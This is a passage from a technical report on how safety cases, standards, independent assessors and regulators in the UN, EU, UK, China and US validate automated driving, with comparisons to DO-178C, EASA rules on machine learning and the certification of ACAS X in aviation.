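| A detector test on continuous recordings | The simulator's model of missed pedestrians | The recordings represent the ODD, and the model captures failures that several components share |
| Two million real encounters with a test driver | The limit on $U$ | The results apply to the new software, and the driver's interventions did not hide collisions |

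$U$ has the weakest support. Showing that it is below $5 \times 10^{-8}$ by counting alone would take about 60 million encounters without such a collision, or 120 million miles.

Combining the parts also lowers confidence. If the limits on $P_{\text{sim}}$ and $U$ each hold with 95% confidence, the developer can be only 90% confident that both hold, unless it can show more about how their errors are related. To guarantee 95% confidence in both, it would need 97.5% confidence in each. The value of $K$ depends partly on judgement about behaviour that few recordings contain, so no statistical formula gives a confidence level for the whole claim.

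### Which standard covers which gap

Standards help the developer decide what the case has to include. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), the two established automotive safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, are not enough for self-driving cars, and newer standards complement them.

**Faults.** ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electronics and software, such as a broken circuit that stops a braking command from reaching the brakes, but not how well the system performs when everything works as designed. Its rules on confidence in software tools matter here because a simulator that wrongly reports a run as safe could hide a fault. The 2018 edition remains current because the third, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), is still a draft. A 12-week ballot on one part of the draft opened on 14 October 2026.

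ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose specification or performance is inadequate. The Cruise car's second movement in San Francisco is an example. The standard calls for separate evaluation of known and unknown dangerous scenarios. It also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, as remote assistance did when a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus. The planned second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), is still a working draft.

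UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address, including the infrastructure, services and support processes that the vehicle relies on. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Its lists of topics are deliberately incomplete, so a safety case that covers only those topics may have gaps. Design teams have to add whatever else their vehicle and ODD call for.

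ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, testing and operation of the whole automated driving system in cars at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where nobody has to. It includes a collision-rate calculation only as an example of how to validate a system, so a failure-probability estimate would fit the standard but isn't required. The document exempts any system that was already in operation or under development when ISO published it in April 2025.

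ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of no unreasonable risk. It gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, such as adaptive stress testing with a neural network, so a developer who relies on that method has to justify its use by other means.

| Standard | Prescribes a validation algorithm? | Sets a numerical pass mark? | Allows a third-party certificate? |
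|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | Only for random hardware failures | Yes, often for a component or process |
| ISO 21448 | No | No, the developer sets the criteria | Yes |
| UL 4600 | No | No | It requires an independent assessment but awards no special certificate |
| ISO/TS 5083 | No | No, a numerical criterion is only an example | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No | Yes |

ISO doesn't certify products, but its licence terms provide for firms that sell certification and auditing based on its publications. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated that the first edition of UL 4600 defined no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. A developer could follow all five standards without running any of the algorithms in earlier sections. If the developer produces a failure probability, the assessor has to compare it with a limit set by the developer or a regulator.

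### Arguing about what nobody has seen

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has dealt with the dangers it found. Some of it comes from known failures that are rare enough to accept, and the rest comes from situations nobody has thought of, which make $U$ hard to limit.

One way to estimate how many surprises remain is to look at how often new ones still turn up. Suppose the team records every kind of situation that was missing from the simulator during its two million encounters, and adds each one afterwards. Twelve kinds appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next encounter brings a kind never seen before at about

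$$\frac{12}{2{,}000{,}000} = 6 \times 10^{-6}.$$

To keep $U$ below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, the car must hit the pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 120 of these new situations. The developer could argue that the car meets this limit because it slows down for anything it can't identify, and could test that behavior with objects absent from its training data. But the estimate depends on how the team sorts situations into kinds. If the team counts a person on crutches and a person on a scooter as one kind, fewer kinds may have appeared only once, which would make the car look safer.

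*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method in which authors write doubts, called defeaters, into the safety case and record how they answered them. In the crosswalk example, one doubt is that the sampler missed collisions with pedestrians who turn back. To answer it, the developer could simulate 5 million random encounters in which the pedestrian turns back. If none ends in a collision, the failure probability in such encounters is below $6 \times 10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence. If 1% of pedestrians turn back, these collisions add less than $6 \times 10^{-9}$ to the total failure probability, which fits within the limit on $P_{\text{sim}}$. Checking by plain sampling that $P_{\text{sim}}$ as a whole is within its limit would take about 300 million runs.

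This works only for doubts someone has thought of, and the answer depends on the 1% being right. A developer that can't answer a doubt should leave it visible in the case and either explain why the risk is acceptable or narrow the ODD.

*Watching the assumptions.* Some doubts about a safety case can be settled only once the vehicle is in service. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists software updates, unforeseen changes in the environment and unexpected edge cases among the things that can invalidate a safety case after release. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, each a measurement with a threshold tied to a claim in the case. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety-engineering firm Edge Case Research, include indicators that check whether the case's assumptions are true as well as whether the vehicle behaves safely.

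The earlier crosswalk example had collision rates of 50 in 10 million on rainy nights and 0.4 in 10 million otherwise. If $f$ is the share of encounters on rainy nights, the overall rate reaches the limit when

$$50f + 0.4(1-f) = 1,$$

which gives $f \approx 1.2\%$. The safety case assumed 1%. The developer could therefore set a threshold of 1.1%, measured over a full year because rain is seasonal. Once the share passes 1.2%, the case no longer supports the claim, even if the car hasn't hit anyone. The developer would have to improve the car or stop operating it on some rainy nights.

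A new software release, a new district or an unexpected kind of crash should also trigger a review. ISO/TS 5083 covers field monitoring, change management and incident handling during operation. A safety case that links each claim to the software it depends on can show which claims to test again. Such links could have prompted new school-bus tests when Waymo changed its prediction software in August 2025, provided that the case contained a claim about school buses.

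### What an independent assessor checks

Under UL 4600, experts on the development team assess the technical content of the safety case. An independent assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* by Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard. For the crosswalk car, the assessor might look for a claim about rainy nights, follow it to the test report and check that the report covers the current software.

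The assessor may be an employee of the developer, though Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The company doesn't have to publish the safety case or announce that it complies.

An assessor can also repeat some of the tests. Koopman and colleagues proposed that certification authorities audit the developer's quality-assurance process and verify a random subset of the developer's work themselves. If 1% of 10,000 test results are wrong, repeating 300 of the tests at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one with a wrong result. But repeating a test in the developer's simulator also repeats the simulator's errors.

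Assessors are also developing road tests. nex24.news' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) reports that the self-driving research car EDGAR drove a route through Berlin three times while three teams from TÜV, the German technical inspection organisations, rated it independently. The drives were meant to test the rating method, not to approve the car. A few drives can reveal recurring errors, such as misreading local traffic signals, but not rare collisions.

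### What assessors have certified so far

Waymo (2025) announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. For the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims, choosing evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. The auditors confirmed that the programme met ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases, and guidance from the Autonomous Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. For remote assistance, they reviewed training and practice and spent several days on site.

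Both audits covered programmes, and neither established how often Waymo's cars crash. The remote assistant's mistake about the Austin school bus in January 2026 shows why a regulator can't treat approval of the programme as a measured error rate. Even a well-run programme will have some human errors, so the mistake doesn't prove that the audit was careless.

Edge Case examined more of the argument at the self-driving truck company Aurora, where it spent three months reviewing the structure of the whole safety case and a representative sample of the evidence, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*. It compared them with UL 4600, ISO 26262, an AVSC framework and US government guidance, and found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". This favourable assessment of the safety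 case doesn't certify that the trucks are safe. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora said he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings.

Companies and journalists often overstate what such reviews show. In 2024, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for working with emergency responders (Waymo, 2024). Gizmodo covered the review under the headline *Waymo says its cars are officially certified against crashing into emergency vehicles*. The delivery-truck company Gatik first announced that its safety case evaluation had received "independent validation" from TÜV SÜD. Gatik (2025) then replaced the release with one whose headline said its approaches "underwent independent assessment".

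A certificate that names a standard can also cover only the development process. In October 2026, Mobileye received TÜV SÜD's first certificate for the development of automatic emergency braking, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026). The audit confirmed that Mobileye's development process complies with ISO 21448.

Statistical test results may gain a clearer role in safety assessment. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that there are few established procedures for using AI test results in conformity assessment. It has formed a partnership with QuantPi, whose platform tests AI systems without access to their internals and reports results with confidence limits. QuantPi's chief executive said that a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products under EU law, had formally recognised the company's evidence. The recognition concerns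 machinery rather than road vehicles, but it provides a way to use black-box test results in an official assessment.

### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

A company that has announced a launch date has a strong reason to conclude that its car is ready. Its engineers could start the safety case from that conclusion and collect whatever supports it. The best-known critique of this kind is Nancy Leveson's *The use of safety cases in certification and regulation* (2011), which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't.

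This has happened in aviation. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers can be just as biased when they run tests or fill in checklists, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. The developer can limit the effect of bias by setting the acceptance criteria before it sees the results, and by paying a separate team to look for defeaters. These precautions help only if the critics can read the case and have the authority to delay a launch. Under UL 4600, the developer can keep the case confidential and employ the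 assessor.

An assessor can ask for earlier versions of the safety case to look for signs that it was written to justify a conclusion already reached. If the developer used the case to make decisions, the records should show claims that failed at first and what the developer changed in the car or its ODD before trying again.

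## How road-vehicle approval deals with the gaps

On 24 June 2026, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), voted for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 apply to systems of Level 3 and above, which do all the driving within their ODD. Neither requires manufacturers to demonstrate a specific failure rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that the GTR relies on a safety case instead of a "single, bright-line performance metric". According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and in-service monitoring.

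### When the rules take effect, and where

Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force around 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to its 1958 vehicle agreement on 30 July, and the regulation will be adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation yet, has no duty to apply it on that date. Some press reports gave the January date, but UN News gave roughly one month after the vote. That figure may have come from the date of the notice, which went out five weeks after the vote.

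The GTR falls under a different agreement, from 1998, and had no such waiting period. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that it entered the agreement's registry on the day of the vote, with the support of 12 parties, including China, the EU and the United States. But a GTR is a template and doesn't change any country's law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start a national process to adopt some or all of it. A party that decides it can't must explain why to WP.29 in writing.

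The agreements also differ in whether one country's approval counts in another. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries applying a regulation under the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals. If a German authority approves a car under Regulation No. 185, Japan can accept that approval without repeating the assessment. The GTR creates no right to such recognition.

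Mutual recognition saves a lot of work, but if the first authority overlooks something, every country that accepts its approval inherits the mistake. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on an authority's competence also apply to countries that accept an approval. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

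Differences in traffic rules between countries are another difficulty. GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVRS session 13* describes a proposal that an authority give the receiving countries at least 30 days' notice before granting an approval that covers several territories. The industry associations OICA (vehicle manufacturers) and CLEPA (suppliers) opposed compulsory notice but were willing to share documents on safe operation.

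### What the manufacturer shows and what the authority checks

The clearest public account of the detailed requirements is a letter to NHTSA from a critic, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States. The letter goes through the January draft of the GTR clause by clause. Negotiators amended the draft before the vote, so some wording may have changed, but the main division of work is as follows.

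| Subject | What the manufacturer supplies | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Processes for managing risk over the system's whole life | Audits the processes |
| Tests | Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads | Assesses the test environments and may run its own tests |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence | Reviews the case, including the choice of scenarios |
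| Operation | Monitoring, reports of serious events and recorded data | Reviews the reports and follows up |

The authority takes most of the test results from the manufacturer. Under the January draft, confirmatory tests were "at the option of the Contracting Party", so a country could adopt the GTR without testing any cars itself. The draft didn't precisely define the scenarios for these tests. It also called for an independent review of the safety case but didn't state whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company.

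An audit of the management system examines how a company works. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the authority or its technical service would verify that the manufacturer's safety policy states principles and objectives, describes who is responsible for safety, and contains evidence of commitment to safety. An auditor can check all of this through documents and interviews, but, as with TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo, these checks don't measure a crash rate.

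Some of the driving requirements are more concrete. The January draft required a car to stay stopped after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. Cruise's car in San Francisco would have broken that rule when it dragged the pedestrian. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that such an agent may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the United States.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars and report serious events. In the January draft, these included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The rules also require a data recorder. A May 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) proposed that the recorder keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. The Cruise car began its second movement within two seconds of contact, so such a recording would have captured it.

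### What a pass means

A pass means that an authority accepted the manufacturer's argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, not that anyone measured the car's failure rate and found it low enough. Two hundred confirmatory tests without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car crashes in fewer than 1.5% of such tests. These tests can expose a careless or dishonest manufacturer but are of little use for checking a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

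"No unreasonable risk shown" could mean that the manufacturer has shown the risk is reasonable, or only that nobody has shown it is unreasonable. The UN rules require the first, since they place the burden of proof on the manufacturer. But they set no numerical limit for unreasonable risk, so an assessor who finds no fault in a well-organised safety case has little basis for refusing approval. In practice, the result may be closer to the second.

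The January draft also contained stricter language, requiring the system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" and stating that its driving "shall not cause collisions". Read literally, the second requirement would rule out the crosswalk car even at its claimed collision rate, unless all of those collisions were someone else's fault. A developer can use a failure probability from importance sampling in the safety case to support the argument about unreasonable risk, but not to establish that the car never causes a collision.

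### Europe, Britain, China and the United States

The EU already has its own type-approval rules for automated driving, which take a similar approach. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex for tests alone to be enough, so the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. UN regulations enter EU law either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules, according to a proposal from the European Commission (2025). Inside Global Tech expected the EU to incorporate Regulation No. 185 soon after the vote, but in late 2026 the regulation was still in its six-month waiting period.

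Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator is also responsible for the journey. The Act's benchmark is a careful and competent human driver. Giving the government false safety information or withholding it is a criminal offence, which matters because so much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. Much of this depends on secondary legislation, and the government's 2025 timetable put full implementation in the second half of 2027.

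China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 reportedly applies from 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions. More detail should make assessments more consistent across laboratories, but it doesn't by itself make rare failures easier to find, because a prescribed test covers only the situations written into it.

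The United States relies on self-certification, and no federal standard in force in May 2026 covered the safety of automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. States can require permits, and their conditions vary. Federal control comes mostly after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA (2021) treats an automated driving system as motor vehicle equipment, so the agency can demand crash reports, investigate defects and require a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Type approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, whereas in the United States NHTSA has to find a defect if the company doesn't report it.

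For years, NHTSA has considered doing more. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the agency asked for comments on a framework to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of automated driving. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a more recent project on how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs. On 31 July 2026, the agency opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, comments remain open until 31 July 2027, so the guidance is unlikely to be complete before then. Manufacturers will not be required to follow it.

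### A fault that the simulator cannot produce

Suppose the crosswalk car's software misclassifies a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of plywood as a roadside sign, so the car drives on. If one pedestrian in a million carries such a board and the car hits one in five of those pedestrians, there will be 2 collisions in 10 million encounters, twice the claimed limit. The simulator contains no boards, so no search or sampling method will find the fault.

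An authority that drives the car through 1,000 real encounters has a 0.1% chance of meeting anyone with a board. In two million encounters with a test driver in the car, the manufacturer would meet two such people on average and has an 86% chance of meeting at least one. But the chance that the car would have hit any of them is only 33%, so in most cases the manufacturer learns about the fault only if someone notices that the software misread a person who came to no harm.

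This is the strongest argument for auditing a company's processes. The auditor can't find the plywood fault, but can ask how the company reviews uneventful drives, who decides which odd detections deserve attention, and whether new situations reach the simulator. The reviewer of the safety case can also ask about large objects that hide a pedestrian's body. Inside Global Tech says that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis for "reasonably foreseeable" conditions. A person with a board is arguably foreseeable, but so are thousands of other situations.

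How far the manufacturer's duty extends also depends on what counts as a road user. In May, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. The draft rules already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether cars would have to respond to insects under this definition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party left the question for a later meeting.

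If nobody catches the fault, the car goes into service. Each year, a thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles have 25 million pedestrian encounters, including 25 with boards and five collisions. The first collision comes after about ten weeks on average. With a pilot fleet of 20 cars, it would take an average of ten years, so a cautious start can leave this kind of fault undiscovered until the fleet grows.

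What happens next depends on the country:

- Under Regulation No. 185, an injury would meet the reporting threshold. The images would show the board, and the manufacturer would have to deal with the risk. Every country that accepted the approval could have the same cars on its roads in the meantime.
- The EU's current rules would follow much the same path, through the manufacturer's safety management system and its reports to the authority.
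- In Britain, once the Act is fully in force, the government could suspend the authorisation. Inspectors could also publish what they learned, which might lead other manufacturers to test for boards.
- In China, a prescribed test would catch the fault before sale only if it included a similar object. Otherwise, discovery would depend on crashes, complaints or the manufacturer's own monitoring.
- In the United States, the collision would lead to a crash report and possibly an investigation and a recall. Sedgwick (2025) reports that only one of the companies involved in a crash now has to file, which removes duplicates but also leaves NHTSA with a single account.

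Waymo's school-bus fault followed the American path, and the company updated its whole fleet within about two months of the first known case. Correcting a fault this way can be fairly quick, but it starts only after the fault has appeared on a public road. For the plywood fault, that would probably be after it has injured a pedestrian.

Monitoring could find the fault sooner if it detected the 20 people a year who escape being hit. The European Commission has studied indicators for this purpose, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such an indicator is useful for following trends across a fleet, but less useful for finding one rare fault. If it wrongly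 flagged 1% of 25 million encounters, engineers would have to search through 250,000 false alerts to find those 20 people.

### Too burdensome, or too weak?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the GTR but objected to much of its content. It found some requirements too vague, arguing in its letter that nobody has defined how well a competent and careful driver performs, and that a duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations creates "an infinite test space". It found others too detailed, such as the requirement to document the qualifications of individual simulation staff. The Alliance also warned that an injury threshold based on medical attention could count someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy as injured, and that American courts could make companies hand over their safety cases in lawsuits.

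The Alliance's main objection is to the review before deployment. NHTSA has no legal power to conduct one, and in the Alliance's view no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft called for. The draft also set no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. The Alliance would prefer document audits and enforcement after deployment. That would suit the existing American system, but it would remove the only point at which an outsider might ask about the plywood before the car is on the road.

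The Alliance wants objective, measurable criteria instead. Regulators haven't written them because, according to an NHTSA statement that the Alliance quotes in its own letter, the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". The estimation methods described earlier could supply part of what is missing, but not the limit that a standard would set.

The same letter makes a good argument that the rules are too weak: regulating a company's processes does not establish a minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the people involved and their judgement. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, likewise describes the rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

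Governments have also found weaknesses. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper listing requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Without instructions for checking a requirement, two authorities may check it differently or not at all, yet other countries have to recognise both approvals. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed tighter rules on handing control back to a person. Under one proposal, the system would have to keep the car under safe control until the handover is complete. Another British paper suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support fails to arrive. GlobalAutoRegs lists all these papers for an October meeting in Sydney.

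Regulators generally reply that the work continues. WP.29 extended the drafting group's mandate by three years, and a separate workshop on applying the rules first met on 15 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the associations of manufacturers and suppliers defended the safety-case approach as a way to combine high levels of safety with room for innovation. But some basic questions remain open, such as how to test whether a safety case is suitable, which is still on the European Commission's list for the next phase.

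Japan wants the group to examine end-to-end driving models, whose decisions are hard to reproduce or to trace to a cause after a crash. A manufacturer that can't reproduce or explain the decision behind a crash can't easily show that an update has fixed the fault. The Netherlands has proposed an audited "AI management system" that would cover data, model development, testing and software changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this system would avoid the need for AI test procedures for individual products and new approvals for updated models. Manufacturers could correct faults faster, but no authority would have to examine an update like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

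## How aircraft and robot certification deal with the gaps

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and they limit catastrophic failures to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, but they don't require a measured failure rate for the software. The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns no failure rate to software because no known method produces estimates that an authority could trust at these levels.

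DO-178C instead sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and Level E is for software that doesn't affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, while Level D software must meet 26. Developers write requirements, trace each one to the code, test the code against them, and have someone other than the author check much of the work. Engineers still calculate failure rates for the hardware from data on its parts.

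The tests are based on the requirements, and a tool measures which parts of the code they exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, this suggests that a test or requirement is missing or that the code has no purpose. At Level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage. *Certification for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Martin, Kim and colleagues, explains that each condition in a decision must independently affect the outcome in some test.

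Suppose a program tells the pilot to climb if another aircraft is close ($A$) and is either below ($B$) or descending ($C$), so the decision is $A \land (B \lor C)$. There are eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough:

| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Climb? | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Yes | The reference case |
| False | True | False | No | Changing only $A$ changes the result |
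| True | False | False | No | Changing only $B$ changes the result |
| True | False | True | Yes | Compared with the row above, changing only $C$ changes the result |

If the programmer typed "and" where the requirement has "or", the first test fails.

This measure is almost worthless for a neural network. The code that runs a network may consist of a few dozen lines that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. A single image can exercise every line, so one test can reach full coverage without showing how the network will handle the next image, which depends on the trained parameters. Besides traceability, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) lists two assumptions that machine learning breaks: that engineers work from requirements, and that people design software for other people to understand.

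### Replacing traceability for learned components

ARP6983/ED-324 is a draft standard meant to fill this gap. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, are writing it together. The draft treats one or more models and the data processing around them as a single component with defined boundaries. Developers set requirements for that component's performance and data, and conventional standards still cover the rest of the aircraft.

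The 2025 draft of the first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model can't keep learning in flight. It also excludes the two highest levels of criticality, A and B. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the two bodies aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new publication target of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

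EASA set the same upper limit in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It would initially accept nothing at Level A or B for supervised learning, and only the lowest level that affects safety for unsupervised learning. It also ruled out assigning a lower level to one item because another backs it up, which is a common way around such limits. EASA's reasons were limited operating experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives.

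The limit also makes statistical testing more practical. Level C usually corresponds to failures that aviation guidance limits to $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, compared with 3 billion hours for the limit on catastrophic failures. A developer could collect 300,000 hours in simulation, and perhaps in flight.

Below the limit, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning planned work to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers have to show that the data represent the conditions of use, and keep the test data separate from the training data. For more critical applications, they also have to give a "generalisation bound", a limit on how badly the model could do on data it wasn't trained on.

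Suppose a runway detector makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images. With 95% confidence, its error rate on further images from the same source is below about 1.2%. At ten images a second, that still allows more than 400 errors an hour. An error rate alone doesn't show how often the aircraft is in danger. That also requires an analysis of the whole system, and simulation could supply part of it.

### Can an authority trust the test tool?

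In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out a principle for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification, a formal assessment of whether it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety work without such a check, the tool needs qualification. DO-330, the companion document to DO-178C on tools, follows much the same logic for conventional software.

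Under this principle, a validation algorithm needs less scrutiny when it finds a failure than when it reports none. If adaptive stress testing finds a near-collision, an engineer can replay it, and how the tool found it no longer matters. If the tool finds nothing, or a sampler returns a failure probability of $10^{-8}$, checking the result independently may take more work than the original test. The developer would then have to show that the tool itself is reliable, including that it doesn't miss whole groups of failures, which is much harder than showing that the program runs correctly.

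### Rules still in draft

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

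EASA published a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, also as a proposal. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may supervise from elsewhere or be absent. This category would include many of the aircraft for which whole-system validation matters most.

EASA can approve a product before the rules are final. According to its AI roadmap, the agency already applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules don't cover. Progress has been slower than EASA hoped. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that the framework would allow a first certification of an AI assistant in 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later gave early 2026 as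 a possible date for an AI-based system that detects other aircraft.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety in aircraft separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. An authority can test a fixed system and approve that version, but if the system keeps changing, the evidence goes out of date. The same happens when a car company updates its software, except that with learning AI nobody chooses when the change happens. The roadmap also makes the designer and developer responsible for meeting the requirements. It is a plan for developing methods of assurance, so an applicant can't comply with it as they would with DO-178C.

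American research hasn't settled the certification methods either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report from June 2026, names collision avoidance as a promising application but reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### How ACAS X reached approval

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X has already gone through the certification process, with simulation playing a central role. In 2018, RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for the version used on large aircraft. The FAA then issued a Technical Standard Order, which lets manufacturers obtain approval for equipment that meets the standard.

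ACAS X's designers optimised it with dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible collisions to score each instruction in each situation. The scores go into a large table, where the onboard computer looks up the best instruction. Researchers have since compressed such tables into neural networks to save memory. These ACAS networks often appear in studies of formal verification, but the approved design uses the table. Its software is conventional code, and a manufacturer can develop it under DO-178C and compare its outputs with those in the standard.

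DO-178C can show that the software reads the table correctly, but not that the table's advice is good, so that evidence had to come from simulation. Kochenderfer, who led much of the early design work, describes the effort in Stanford HAI's *Transportation and AI* (2020), which reports that validating such systems often takes billions of simulations.

Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of ACAS X with the older TCAS in nearly six million simulated encounters. If each encounter counts equally, ACAS X had about 1,000 near-collisions and TCAS about 1,300. This evidence was persuasive because the difference is far too large to be chance. The designers could measure it by counting near-collisions because the simulated encounters were already dangerous. In real flight, air traffic control and the pilots prevent most conflicts before either system has to act.

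The question was also which of two systems performed better. If the simulated pilots reacted half a second too quickly, both systems would look better than they are, but the ranking might well stay the same. A similar modeling error could make an absolute claim, such as the one for the crosswalk car, false. The designers also had decades of experience with TCAS and could build their simulated encounters from large collections of radar tracks.

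Adaptive stress testing played a smaller role. It found individual failures for the designers to fix or accept, and approval did not require a failure rate from it.

Other evidence covered what the simulations could not. The FAA flew prototypes against real aircraft to check surveillance and timing. Analysts replayed recorded traffic to see how often the system would alert pilots unnecessarily, because pilots learn to distrust a system with too many false alarms. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins calculated which instructions are safe under stated assumptions about how aircraft move, and found situations in which a development version issued an unsafe one. Each manufacturer still has to show that its equipment meets the standard, and each installation needs its own approval.

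Large-scale simulation contributed to a certificate for ACAS X, and it was probably the most important evidence about the quality of the system's advice. But ACAS X had advantages that a robotaxi doesn't have to the same degree: a narrow task, a few variables that engineers could model from data, an older system for comparison, and pilots and controllers as other layers of protection.

### Robots: limit the harm instead of trusting the controller

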